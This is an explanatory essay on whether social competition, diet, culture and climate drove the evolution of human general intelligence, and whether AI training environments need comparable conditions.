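# Did social competition and the ancestral environment make humans generally intelligent, and does AI need similar conditions?

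## The question and the ideas it rests on

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems in many domains, including unfamiliar ones. Humans have far more of it than any other living species, and researchers since Darwin have argued about why. Some point to group life, especially competition among members who gained by outwitting one another. Others point to the need to find food and cope with changing habitats, or to the value of skills that people learn from one another.

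The argument also matters to AI developers, who are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. If human ancestors became generally intelligent only because of their environment and their rivals, developers might have to recreate similar conditions. Ngo (2020), in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, framed this as a question about the training environment, meaning the data, tasks and feedback from which an AI system learns. Given enough computing power, perhaps many training environments would lead to general intelligence, or perhaps very few would.

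In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan 2022), Ngo accepted a contrast between a narrow intelligence, which can do one specific task, and a general one, which can do a wide variety. Chess programs are the standard example of narrow intelligence. They play at the top level without anything like the general intelligence people once expected a machine would need. Mathematics is a good example of general intelligence, because people can do it although their ancestors never evolved for it.

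### Three claims in one question

The question of whether social competition made humans intelligent, and whether AI therefore needs it too, combines three separate claims. The historical claim is that the ancestral environment, meaning the physical and social conditions under which the human lineage evolved over the last few million years, caused human general intelligence. The necessity claim is that general intelligence cannot arise without such conditions. The transfer claim is that what holds for evolution also holds for training AI systems.

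Flight shows that a condition can help explain how an ability evolved without being necessary for that ability. Suppose that the ancestors of birds took to the air because gliding between trees kept them away from predators. Trees and predators would then be part of the history of bird flight, but they would not be necessary for flight, since insects and bats evolved it separately. Aircraft designers would not need them either. Byrnes (2021) points out in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but never ran anything like an evolutionary search for a body that flies.

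Intelligence may differ from flight. Several groups of animals evolved wings, so biologists can compare them to see which circumstances they shared, but only one lineage has evolved the ability to do mathematics. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) describes the growth of the human brain as effectively a single data point, and nobody can rerun human evolution with one condition removed. This makes it hard to establish that social competition and the ancestral environment made humans generally intelligent, and harder still to establish that general intelligence requires such conditions.

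If social competition played no part in making humans intelligent, then the necessity claim is false, because humans would be an example of general intelligence arising without it. But proof that it did play a part would settle nothing about AI without arguments for the necessity and transfer claims as well. Ngo's version of the necessity claim is a weaker one. According to what he calls the hard paths hypothesis, environments that lead readily to general intelligence are rare, and a system trained in an ordinary environment tends to get stuck with narrow skills. The easy paths hypothesis is the opposite view, that many environments would suffice.

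### What there is to explain

Brains rarely fossilise, so researchers estimate their size from the space inside fossil skulls. Tattersall (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, puts this volume at about 350 ml in the earliest hominins (humans and the extinct species closer to them than to chimpanzees). The mean for *Homo sapiens* peaked at 1,499 ml in the late Paleolithic, a fourfold increase over some seven million years, and has fallen slightly since.

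Most of the increase in brain size came late. The australopiths, who lived from about 4.2 to 2 million years ago, had brains only about 20% larger than a chimpanzee's, according to *From fossils to mind* (de Sousa, Beaudet and colleagues, 2023). Average volume then rose from about 600 cubic centimetres in *Homo habilis*, an early member of the human genus, to 1,350 in people today, which is roughly three times the australopith volume.

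Researchers disagree about whether that rise was gradual or came in bursts, which matters for explaining its cause. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, grouped fossils into 100,000-year intervals and found two bursts of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, each after a long standstill. Tattersall also sees standstills, and takes them as evidence against social explanations because rivalry within a species should have increased brain size smoothly. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found nearly the opposite. They analysed 285 fossil braincases, allowing for body mass and for uncertainty about dates and family relationships, and found that brains grew within species, and faster in the later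 ones.

The analysis by Püschel and colleagues is the better test because it separates growth within a species from differences between species, which a single time series mixes together. Its results are evidence against one constant pressure acting on all hominins alike. We would expect an accelerating rise from a feedback in which each gain makes a further gain more valuable. But the feedback could have run through social life, culture, technology or language, and we can't tell which from skulls because all of these fit the curve.

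The growth is puzzling partly because the brain uses so much energy. The adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and takes about 20% of its daily energy. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity of the human brain* gives the brain's share of resting energy as 3–4% in most mammals, about 8% in monkeys and apes, and 20–25% in humans. The share is far higher in children. Kuzawa and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, calculated from brain scans that the brain's demand peaks in childhood at the equivalent of 66% of resting metabolism, or 43% of everything the body needs in a day. The body grows slowly while the brain's demand is highest. A hominin child with a larger brain needed more food and took longer to grow up, so the larger brain, or some other trait that grew along with it,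 must have led to enough extra surviving descendants to make up for these disadvantages. Biologists call any condition that makes some inherited traits leave more descendants than others a selection pressure. The rival theories of human intelligence are mostly theories about which selection pressure was responsible.

No other species closely matches human abilities, but that does not put humans at the top of an evolutionary ladder. Leadbeater and Thornton (2025), in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, reject the ladder and treat each living species as the endpoint of its own evolutionary line. Chickadees in harsh climates, for example, have evolved good spatial memory because they must find the food they stored, and nothing suggests that this memory is a step toward human abilities such as algebra.

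### Brain size as a stand-in

Almost all of this evidence concerns brain size, which researchers use as a proxy for intelligence because they cannot test extinct species such as *Homo erectus*. *Adding the neuro to cognition* (Healy, 2022) traces how brain size came to be used in place of testing even for living animals, since researchers can measure it in species they could never bring into a laboratory.

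There is reason to think it works, up to a point, because larger brains tend to contain more neurons, and more neurons with more connections should be able to process more information. In *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes in overall number of neurons*, Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019) tested the link between brain size and neuron number in guppies. They compared females from lines bred for larger or smaller brains, which differed by more than 15% in relative brain mass, and found that the larger-brained females had correspondingly more neurons. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles add a parallel from AI, where enlarging artificial neural networks has considerably improved their performance.

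Brain size is a poor guide to intelligence across species. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, 2014) notes that an elephant's brain weighs 4.5–5 kg, three to four times as much as a human's. The usual correction is the encephalization quotient, which divides a species' brain mass by the mass expected for its body size. Humans score 7–8 and African elephants 1.3, which seems more plausible, but an extinct dwarf elephant from Sicily scored between 5 and 7. The quotient also ranks capuchin monkeys and gorillas in the wrong order, which *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* counts against it. Neuron counts are a better guide, though *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) describes even those as too noisy a guide to what a species can do.

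*Homo floresiensis*, a hominin about a metre tall that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between roughly 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, had a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres, no bigger than an australopith's. It still made sophisticated tools, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024). Brain size is probably a tolerable guide to the broad trend in the human line, but we can't tell from it when general intelligence appeared, or why a bigger brain brought general ability instead of more special skills.

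### Other people as part of the environment

The ancestral environment included other hominins as well as grassland, predators and bad weather. Ngo's list of things that may have steered human ancestors towards general intelligence includes large groups, cooked meat, coordination during hunting, sexual selection, long childhoods, teaching, detecting people who break norms, dexterous fingers, vocal ability and sharp senses. Meat is a physical condition, and fingers, voices and senses are features of the body. Most of the rest is social, though group hunting is both physical and social.

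The difference matters because other people adapt. A nut doesn't get harder to crack when someone learns to crack it, but a rival who keeps losing arguments or mates has a reason to get cleverer, and over generations selection can favour the cleverer rivals. Leadbeater and Thornton call the division between social and ecological intelligence artificial, since wild animals face both kinds of problem mixed together. That is a fair warning about the historical claim, but AI developers can separate the two. They can put one learner alone in a rich simulated landscape, or a thousand learners in an almost empty one. Which part of the ancestral environment made humans generally intelligent therefore matters a good deal for the transfer claim.

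### Evolution and machine training side by side

Natural selection and machine training both improve something by repeatedly scoring it and keeping what scores well. In natural selection, mutation and the reshuffling of genes vary the genome, and the score is the number of descendants. Mutations occur whether or not they help, and selection can only make the more successful existing variants more common.

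Current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the network predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous amount of text. After each batch of predictions, a procedure called gradient descent calculates which way to nudge each weight to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. A simple example is a program that learns to play Pac-Man using its score as the reward.

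People also learn, which complicates the comparison. Evolution changes genomes over many generations, while learning changes one person's brain, for at most that person's lifetime.

| | What varies | What sets the score | What lasts | What the learner starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genomes in a population | Number of descendants | Genes | Genomes of the previous generation |
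| Learning within a lifetime | Connections in one brain | Rewards and errors of prediction | Skills and knowledge until death, plus whatever others pick up | A brain grown from the genome, and other people to learn from |
| Pretraining | Weights of one network | Accuracy in predicting text | The adjusted weights | Random weights, a design chosen by engineers, and human writing |
| Reinforcement learning | Weights of one network | Reward for actions | The adjusted weights | Today, usually a pretrained network |

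The starting point makes a large practical difference. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy recalled an early OpenAI project to train agents to operate web pages by keyboard and mouse in an October 2025 interview with Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). The agents began by pressing keys at random and hardly ever earned a reward, so they had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now train such agents on top of a language model, which already has useful representations of the world.

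Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution" because it gives a network many abilities before reinforcement learning begins, much as evolution gives a zebra the ability to run within minutes of birth. Patel objected that the human genome holds only about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must have supplied a way of learning rather than the knowledge itself. The weights of a trained network, by contrast, are comparable to the finished brain. Karpathy largely agreed, but replied that during pretraining a network both absorbs knowledge and develops general procedures, including an ability to pick up new patterns from the text it is given. If he is right, pretraining combines part of what evolution provides to humans with part of what they learn in childhood.

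Byrnes compares the genome to the program code that engineers write, learning within a lifetime to the training run, and the adult to the trained system. He thinks the more natural comparison, between evolution and training, is wrong. In his version, evolution has no counterpart in the machine because the engineers do its job. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, supports this with a rough calculation. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the 20 years of a generation, while evolution takes a single step. Then the brain dies, and of what it learned, only what has passed into culture survives. No AI developer trains systems that way. Pope also considers a Stone Age hunter and a modern office worker to be two separate training runs of nearly the same learning system, so he denies that humans were "trained" in the ancestral environment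 and now operate in the modern one.

Much of the transfer claim depends on whether training an AI is more like evolution or more like a single lifetime. If it is more like evolution, the ancestral environment corresponds to the training environment, and it makes sense to ask whether AI systems need rivals and scarcity in theirs. If it is more like a lifetime, the nearest human counterpart to the training environment is a childhood, with its language and teachers. The ancestral environment then matters only through the learning system it left in the genome, and engineers may be able to design such a system by other means.

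## The case that social competition made humans intelligent

According to the social intelligence hypothesis, the demands of group life drove the evolution of intelligence, which people later applied to science and technology. Until the 1980s, most researchers thought instead that human ancestors became clever by making tools, finding food and avoiding danger, and that complex societies followed as a by-product. The psychologist Richard Byrne, who helped popularize the hypothesis, recounts its history in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* (2018).

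### From toolmaking to politics

Michael Chance and Allan Mead proposed an early version in 1953. They were impressed by how male baboons manoeuvred around one another, and suggested that social challenges might select for greater intelligence in general. Alison Jolly reached a similar view in 1966 from her work on lemurs in Madagascar. The lemurs were highly social but seemed inept with objects, so it was hard to see their society as a product of technical intelligence. She suggested that intelligence might result from the complexity of social living. The Scientist's *Esteemed Primatologist Dies* gives a milder version of her claim, that social behaviour mattered as much to the development of intelligence as toolmaking and hunting did.

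Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, made the fullest early case. Apes in laboratories solve problems that take real reasoning, yet he knew of no report of a wild chimpanzee using its full reasoning powers on a practical problem. He had spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains, where food was plentiful and predators were few, and they did little but eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees do fish for termites with probes, but a researcher who tried it could not work out in advance which probe to use or where to stick it, and had to learn by trial and error or by copying an experienced chimpanzee. Humphrey concluded that practical life mostly calls for knowledge rather than reasoning. Since natural selection tends to remove abilities that use a lot of resources and have no use, he argued that apes' reasoning must serve some other purpose.

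Humphrey thought intellect was for dealing with other animals, and he proposed that "the chief role of creative intellect is to hold society together". In his reading, Robinson Crusoe's life became really difficult when Man Friday arrived. Humphrey compared social life to chess, in which a player has to consider the opponent's possible replies, and then the replies to those. In social life, the evidence is also ambiguous and changes as a result of the animal's own actions.

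Humphrey's account of how this happened has two stages. At first, group life is useful because the young can learn techniques from experienced elders. That favours long childhoods and keeping older animals around, which fills the group with relatives and dependants of all ages who want the same food and mates. An animal then needs good judgement to do well for itself without wrecking the group it depends on. In the second stage, the process reinforces itself because an animal's opponents belong to its own breeding population. Any inherited trait that helps it outwit them will spread, so the next generation faces cleverer opponents and greater social skill becomes worth having. He called this social arms race a ratchet.

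The Machiavellian label came later. In 1982 the primatologist Frans de Waal quoted Machiavelli to explain how chimpanzees choose their allies, and Byrne and Andrew Whiten called their 1988 collection of papers *Machiavellian Intelligence*. They described, among other cases, a young monkey that screamed when it saw an adult with good food. Its mother rushed over and drove the adult away, leaving the food to the youngster.

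Stories like this made the hypothesis seem to be only about deceit. Byrne objects that Machiavelli advised princes to be kind and generous for as long as it benefited them, and that the hypothesis covers friendship, reconciliation and mutual help as much as trickery. De Waal was also uneasy about the label. The Montreal Review's *Machiavellian intelligence in primates and Machiavelli* quotes his example of an adult male waiting for the right moment to make peace with a rival, which takes a lot of intelligence but isn't Machiavellian in the usual sense. Humphrey had also included sympathy, meaning a tendency to adopt a partner's goals as partly one's own.

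Cooperation and deceit are hard to separate, because when animals help only those that help them, a cheat that escapes detection gets help without giving any. McNally and Jackson (2013) showed this with a simple game model in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*. They also found that primate species with more forms of cooperation practise more deception.

Humphrey admitted that his thesis required a correlation across species between social complexity and intelligence, and that nobody had an agreed way to measure either. Robin Dunbar's version, the social brain hypothesis, made the idea testable by using group size as a measure of social complexity and brain size as a measure of intelligence. Group size is a sensible choice because the number of possible relationships grows faster than the number of members. A group of 10 contains 45 pairs, and a group of 50 contains 1,225.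 Studies of primates and some other mammals found that species with larger groups tended to have larger brains, or a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain that has expanded most in primates. The correlation appeared mainly in species that live in lasting groups whose members know each other as individuals. It did not appear in winter flocks of finches or herds of deer, as the hypothesis predicts, because animals that don't know each other have few alliances or rivalries to manage. Researchers have since disputed the correlation using later species comparisons, especially those that include diet.

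### Why humans and not baboons

Group size alone can't explain why humans in particular became so intelligent. Flinn, Geary and Ward (2005), in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races*, point out that hominin groups were probably no larger than those of other apes. They took their own explanation from two essays that the biologist Richard Alexander published in 1989 and 1990.

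Alexander argued that hominins became so good at coping with predators, climate and food shortages that they turned into "their own principal hostile force of nature". Flinn and colleagues call this condition ecological dominance, and consider a species dominant to the extent that its own members, rather than outside forces, determine which individuals leave descendants. A species can flourish without being dominant in this sense, as cold viruses do, because outside forces still shape its evolution. Lions have little to fear from predators, but hunger and disease may still do more than other lions to determine which of them leave descendants.

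Many animals compete with their own kind without becoming especially clever; stags, for example, evolved antlers. According to Flinn and colleagues, humans differed because they competed through coalitions, which shift and have to be negotiated. People had to do well within their alliance, which also had to do well against others. Hunting parties stop gaining from extra members at a fairly small size, but an alliance facing a bigger alliance has a reason to keep recruiting. A group that organises itself well for conflict can also hunt and protect its children better. This makes it even more dominant, so its numbers grow and members of the species matter even more to one another's success.

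Pair bonds are also part of this account. Humans form fairly exclusive couples inside groups that contain many adult men, while gorillas usually breed in groups with one male and chimpanzees mate promiscuously. A man who is reasonably sure which children are his has more reason to protect and feed them, which helps support a long, helpless childhood. But he also has to cooperate with men who might compete for his partner. Flinn and colleagues think that doing both at once posed new mental problems.

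Flinn and colleagues tested the account against fossils. If it is right, ecological dominance should have grown before or alongside the brain, and brains should have grown most in rich habitats with dense populations. If harsh climates drove intelligence, brains should have grown most where life was hardest. *Homo erectus*, which appeared about 1.8 million years ago, had smaller teeth and jaws than its predecessors, used tools more systematically and apparently ate more meat. It also spread from Africa as far as Georgia and Java. Over the species' existence, the difference in body size between the sexes shrank. In living primates, a small difference is associated with monogamy and alliances among males. Flinn and colleagues found no association between climate and hominin brain size, and no jump in brain size accompanying later advances in hunting, such as spears about 400,000 years ago.

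They concede that a better diet at the start of brain growth also fits food-based theories. Their test also rules out less than it seems to, because in their account intelligence and ecological dominance increase each other, so many different sequences of gradual change would fit. Their claim that only one species can occupy the human niche is doubtful too, since *Homo floresiensis* survived until about 50,000 years ago, although it had an island to itself for much of that time.

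Rivalry between groups may not be unique to humans. Ashton, Kennedy and Radford (2020), in *Interactions with conspecific outsiders as drivers of cognitive evolution*, argue that research on social intelligence has focused almost entirely on interactions within groups. They use the term "Napoleonic" intelligence for the ability to turn dealings with outsiders of one's own species to advantage. Unlike a predator, a neighbour may be a source of mates or territory as well as a threat. An animal may meet its neighbours only every few days or weeks, and has to judge them from limited evidence such as droppings. A larger group will usually win if its members can gang up on single opponents, but individual fighting ability matters more in a series of duels. An animal that can estimate the size of a rival group and guess what kind of fight to expect can avoid battles it would lose.

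Conflict with outsiders can also complicate life within a group. Members disagree over whether to fight, and have reason to remember who did their share. Ashton and colleagues suggest that rivalry within the group and rivalry with outsiders might together favour intelligence by more than the sum of their separate effects. Writing about people, Alexander similarly asked in *Predicting the Future* (2022) whether the harmony of families and local communities takes the form it does partly because it prepares people for the next conflict.

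### How the race runs, and what stops it

All these versions depend on rivals' skill increasing over the generations, unlike the difficulty of cracking nuts. Success against a rival depends on relative skill, so an individual can fall behind just because rivals improve.

*The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) simulates contests in which an individual with *d* more points of social skill than a rival wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*/2)), where e is about 2.718. Under this rule, equal rivals each win half the time. Someone born with one extra point wins 62% of contests and, if offspring are proportional to contests won, has 24% more offspring than average, so the trait spreads. Once everyone has the extra point, they all win half the time again. Someone without it would then win only 38% of contests, and only 8% after five such rounds.

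Now suppose each extra point also lowers the chance of surviving to adulthood. In this invented example, the first point cuts that chance by 2%, the second by a further 4%, the third by a further 6%, and so on. An advantage of 24% outweighs a cut of 18% but not one of 20%, so the race stops after nine rounds. By then the chance of survival has fallen by more than 60%, and nobody wins more contests than at the start.

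Selection for nut-cracking works differently, even with the same survival losses. Suppose an individual already opens 90% of the nuts it tries, and one more point of skill raises this to 95% and another to 97.5%. The first point brings in 5.6% more food for a 2% loss of survival, which is worth it. The second brings in 2.6% more for a 4% loss, which isn't. Selection stops after one round because few nuts are left unopened.

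The race among rivals also slows when contests decide a smaller share of matings. If they decide only half in this example, a one-point lead is worth 12% rather than 24%, and the race ends after five rounds.

Brains use up food throughout childhood and adult life, which limits their size. Dunbar (1998) describes an argument that the limit comes even earlier, from the energy a mother can spare for the fetus beyond her own basic needs. Time is another limit, and Humphrey expected the race for intelligence to end when settling a social argument took more time than anyone could spare. He noted that an animal that spends all morning socialising has to be twice as productive in the afternoon. Learning also takes time, and a brain that can hold many clever tricks is only a burden until there are tricks to learn and time to learn them.

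Enemies outside the species stop many other arms races within it. A male guppy with a bigger, brighter tail attracts more females but also more predators. Flinn and colleagues think the human arms race was unusual because the skilled cooperation it produced reduced outside dangers. That would remove one limit on the race, but competing would still take energy and time.

### Two models of the race

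Humphrey and Alexander's verbal arguments leave open whether the race would start and how long it would take. Gavrilets and Vose built a simulation to find out. Its populations contain 50 to 150 individuals, and the males compete for mates using learned strategies. Two inherited traits matter: learning ability, which sets how fast a male picks up strategies, and cerebral capacity, which sets how many he can hold. Both start at zero, and higher values of either reduce survival. Males occasionally invent strategies, which others may copy. More effective strategies tend to be harder to learn. A male's social skill is the total effectiveness of the strategies he knows, and the contest rule above determines how skill translates into matings. The number of females for a male who wins every contest is set at 5, 10 or 20.

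Gavrilets and Vose ran their model with 243 combinations of settings, 40 times each, for about 30,000 generations. For thousands of generations almost nothing happened, because learning ability and the capacity to store strategies are useless without each other, and having only one reduces fitness. The race could begin only when both traits arose by chance and lasted long enough for their owners to learn from someone else. With realistic settings, this took about 5,000 to 25,000 generations. Strategies, learning ability and capacity then increased rapidly together, reaching substantial levels within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations. The paper's overall estimate for significant cognitive abilities to evolve is 10,000 to 20,000 generations, or 200,000 to 400,000 years at 20 years a generation, which is short by the standards of human evolution.

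Some of the details fit the Machiavellian story less well. Capacity grew faster and further than learning ability. Strategies became simpler over time, because simple ones spread more quickly from one male to another. The competition therefore produced brains that stored many simple strategies rather than increasingly complex ones. Stronger rivalry made brains only a little bigger. In one set of runs, cutting the number of females for a male who beat all his rivals from 20 to 5 reduced average capacity from 57.0 to 47.5, about a sixth.

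The model's survival penalty was also mild. By its formula, a child with the highest possible capacity and learning ability still has a 78% chance of surviving to adulthood, compared with 100% for a child with neither. In the standard runs, capacity rose until it reached the ceiling Gavrilets and Vose had set, and only learning ability settled at a level where the harm to survival balanced the benefits. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of where a real arms race would have ended. Gavrilets and Vose also assumed that social skill brings more matings, which is a large part of what proponents of the hypothesis have to show.

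McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) avoided that assumption by letting the results of games determine how valuable intelligence was. They simulated 50 small neural networks whose environment consisted only of one another. Each network played repeated rounds against every other, choosing in each round whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, the game was the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators score 6 points each and two defectors score 2 each, while a lone defector scores 7 and the cooperator it exploits scores 1. In a single round, defecting pays better whatever the other player does. The other version was the snowdrift game, in which two cooperators score 5 each, two defectors score 1 each, a lone defector scores 8 and the cooperator it exploits scores 2. Cooperating with a defector is therefore better than also defecting, so some cooperation survives even in single rounds.

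Each network received the two players' scores from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating. Between input and output, it could have up to ten processing nodes and up to ten memory nodes, which kept traces of earlier rounds. A network with none of these nodes could only always cooperate or always defect. McNally and colleagues used the number of nodes as their measure of intelligence and subtracted 0.01 points for each one. Networks with higher scores left more offspring, and mutation altered the connections and sometimes added or removed a node. The researchers ran each game ten times, with 50,000 generations per run.

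Familiar strategies appeared without anyone programming them. Some networks behaved much like tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Others resembled Pavlov, which repeats a move that scored well and otherwise switches. Many used longer memories, for instance to keep cooperating after one defection but not after two. Some were false cooperators, which cooperated at first and then defected. Selection for extra nodes was strongest when cooperation was rising above the level that single rounds would support. That level is zero in the prisoner's dilemma and was about 23% of moves in the snowdrift game.

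The arms race also appeared, but only under some conditions. In the snowdrift game, selection for intelligence grew stronger as tit-for-tat-like and Pavlov-like networks became more common, with rank correlations of 0.20 and 0.24 (1 is a perfect match). In the prisoner's dilemma, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.32 when at least half of all moves were cooperative, but slightly negative when fewer were. A network gains little by remembering who did what when the others all defect.

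The networks also became simpler at times. Once clever networks had made cooperation common, simple networks that always cooperated could do as well without the fitness penalty for extra nodes. They spread, defectors then exploited them, and cooperation collapsed until responsive strategies returned. This is a problem for the idea that social competition works like a ratchet, because a trait with a fitness penalty can disappear once it is no longer needed. Humans may have escaped this cycle because they faced many kinds of social problem at once. McNally and colleagues suggest as much when they note that playing several games together could make strategies much more complex. Their own networks only had to choose whether to cooperate, and the largest had 20 internal nodes, so they don't show whether skill at such decisions could grow into general ability.

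Both models show that, under stated assumptions, a social arms race could start from nothing and favour larger brains despite their costs, but they can't show that this happened among hominins. A simulation in which better foraging selected for larger brains would equally show that foraging could have been the cause. Only evidence from fossils and living species can distinguish between these histories. Gavrilets and Vose say they don't aim to explain why the explosion took place only in the human line. Their starting conditions, small groups of males who compete for mates and can learn from one another, are hardly unique to humans.

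Humphrey argued that a complicated society takes up time its members could have spent feeding themselves, so it should evolve only where better techniques bring in much more food. Chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania become less sociable in years of poor harvest, and he guessed that they can't spare the time. He thought technical knowledge brought in more and more food on the savanna, which gave human ancestors who moved there time for a more complicated social life. If he was right, the historical claim has to include both the social competition that drove the growth of intelligence and the better techniques for getting food that made it possible.

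## The case for food, climate and culture

Humphrey thought that better ways of getting food mattered because they left human ancestors more time for social life. According to the ecological intelligence hypothesis, the challenge of finding and processing food, or of coping with changing habitats, itself drove the evolution of intelligence. In cultural accounts, as in Humphrey's, other people were essential, but mainly as sources of useful knowledge.

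### Food that takes decades to master

Humphrey's gorillas had food all around them, but human hunter-gatherers mostly eat things that are hard to get. *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution* (Kaplan, Hill and colleagues, 2000) compared ten hunter-gatherer societies with four chimpanzee communities. Chimpanzees spend about 95% of their feeding time on food they can simply pick, such as fruit and leaves, 3% on food they have to extract, and 2% on food they hunt. Hunter-gatherers get only 8% of their energy from food they can simply pick. Another 32% comes from food they have to extract from the ground, a shell or a toxic plant, and 60% comes from hunting.

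The harder the food is to get, the later people become good at getting it. Among the Ache of Paraguay, the amount of fruit a person brings in each day peaks in the mid to late teens, honey and palm starch in the late twenties, and meat at about 35. Among the Hiwi, another South American people, women dig roots fastest between about 35 and 45, and ten-year-old girls dig at only 15% of the top adult rate.

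Hunting may require a lot of reasoning, though Humphrey doubted that practical life in general did. Hunters combine what they know about the season, the weather, an animal's habits and its fresh tracks, and revise their guesses as they go. They imitate calls to lure animals down from trees, smoke others out of burrows and drive aquatic prey into traps. Kaplan and colleagues recorded the Ache killing at least 78 species of mammal. At the time, nobody had analysed in detail how hunters learn all this, so it was unclear how much they work out for themselves and how much they learn from others.

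Adults have to feed children while they learn. In the three societies with suitable records, children had eaten more than 25% of their lifetime food by age 15 but had produced less than 5% of their lifetime output. Adults can make up for this only by producing a large surplus for many years. A 15-year-old hunter-gatherer can expect to live another 39 years, compared with another 15 for a wild chimpanzee of the same age.

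Kaplan and colleagues built a model of this trade-off, in which selection favours whatever gives an individual the most energy for reproduction over a lifetime. Leaving aside the energy spent on staying alive, the total for someone who has survived infancy is

*e*^(−*μt*) × *P* / (*μ* − *g*)

Here *t* is the length of childhood in years, *μ* the yearly death rate, *P* the amount a new adult produces, and *g* the yearly rate at which production then grows with experience.

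The first factor is the chance of surviving childhood. Low death rates favour long childhoods. At a death rate of 2% a year, five more years of childhood would reduce the chance of reaching adulthood by about 10%, so they would be worthwhile only if they raised adult production by more than 10.5%. At 4% a year, they would have to raise it by more than 22%.

Learning in adulthood makes survival more valuable in turn. At a death rate of 2% a year, adults whose production stays constant can expect to produce 50 times their first year's output over the rest of their lives. If learning raises their production by 1% a year, they can expect to produce 100 times that output. Selection then favours putting more energy into staying alive, which lowers the death rate and makes an even longer childhood worthwhile. However, lifetime energy for reproduction is a valid measure of evolutionary success only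 under some assumptions about what limits population growth, so the result is less general than it appears from the formula.

This model has no separate term for the brain. Kaplan and Robson (2002) added one in *The emergence of humans*, treating the brain as an investment that uses energy early in life and brings in food later. They then made the environment harder to learn, so that individuals produced less when young and more when older, while their expected total production stayed the same. This raised both the optimal brain size and the optimal amount of energy to spend on survival. A way of life that takes long to learn can therefore select for large brains and long lives together.

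But long childhoods may have another explanation. *Evidence for the Adaptive Learning Function of Work and Work-Themed Play* describes a rival view that low adult death rates delayed maturity regardless of any need to learn. In one version, grandmothers who helped raise their daughters' children left more descendants. *Ontogeny of Foraging Competence in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus capucinus)* notes that critics of the learning explanation also cite studies in which young primates foraged as well as adults long before they bred, and in which strength explained the remaining differences better than skill.

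The best reply comes from hunting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* (Richerson and Boyd, 2020) describes research which found that Ache hunters bring in the most meat some years after their strength peaks. The case is weaker for gathering, since Hadza women in Tanzania seem to reach their full rate of digging roots by early adulthood.

### Cooking and the energy for a larger brain

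A diet of meat, roots and nuts also helps to explain how human ancestors could support a larger brain. Guts use a lot of energy too, and rich food needs less gut to digest it, which leaves more energy for the brain. Cooking makes digestion easier still, because heat starts to break food down before it is eaten. According to the cooking hypothesis, control of fire increased the energy people got from food, which allowed brains to grow while guts and teeth shrank. Better diets and larger brains may also have reinforced each other. Leadbeater and Thornton describe a version of the ecological hypothesis in which cleverer animals find better food, which supplies the energy for further brain growth.

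The dates make it hard to argue that cooking was the first cause. Richerson and Boyd mention a waterlogged site from about 780,000 years ago where people apparently ate many plants that need cooking. That is more than a million years after the first burst of brain growth that Gingerich identified, though earlier fires may have left no trace. Cooking also explains only how our ancestors could get enough energy for a larger brain. A species with spare energy could instead grow bigger bodies or have more young, so the larger brain must have been useful for something.

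### Changing climates

General intelligence may have been useful for coping with change. The palaeoanthropologist Richard Potts proposed that large swings in climate favoured generalists, which could live in many conditions, over animals adapted to one habitat. He called this variability selection. It differs from the older idea that human ancestors became clever because the savanna was harsh. An animal can adapt to a harsh habitat, such as a desert, with a fixed set of traits if the habitat stays the same.

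An invented example shows why changing conditions can favour flexibility. Suppose a population of specialists grows by a factor of 1.5 in a wet generation and shrinks to 0.7 of its size in a dry one, while a population of generalists grows by a factor of 1.05 in both. The specialists have the higher average growth factor, 1.1, but over one wet and one dry generation they increase by only 5%, while the generalists increase by about 10%.

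Real climates often changed much more slowly. *Pleistocene climate variability in eastern Africa influenced hominin evolution* presents a record of the past 620,000 years from sediment cores. Stable humid periods lasted from about 10,000 to more than 100,000 years, and stressful periods of drought and rapid fluctuation lasted from about 1,000 to 10,000. Even the shorter humid periods gave specialists hundreds of generations to replace generalists. Variability selection is more plausible if it acted among whole populations, a possibility that *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo* also considers. Populations that had lost their flexibility would have died out in the bad periods, while more flexible ones survived.

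Maslin, Shultz and Trauth (2015), in *A synthesis of the theories and concepts of early human evolution*, link brain growth to pulses of climate change. They argue that East Africa was gradually drying, with episodes when extreme wet and dry periods alternated quickly. One candidate is the period from 1.9 to 1.8 million years ago. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* reports that *Homo erectus* appeared then, with a brain about 40% larger than that of *Homo habilis*. But Flinn and colleagues found no association between climate and brain size across hominin fossils, and a single coincidence in timing is weak evidence against their finding.

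Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, raise a more basic objection. Climate swings back and forth, so it should favour flexibility without pushing brain size in one direction for two million years. Other African mammals lived through the same swings, and none followed a path like the human one. Potts can answer that hominins already walked upright and ate many kinds of food, but then much of the explanation lies in those traits rather than in climate.

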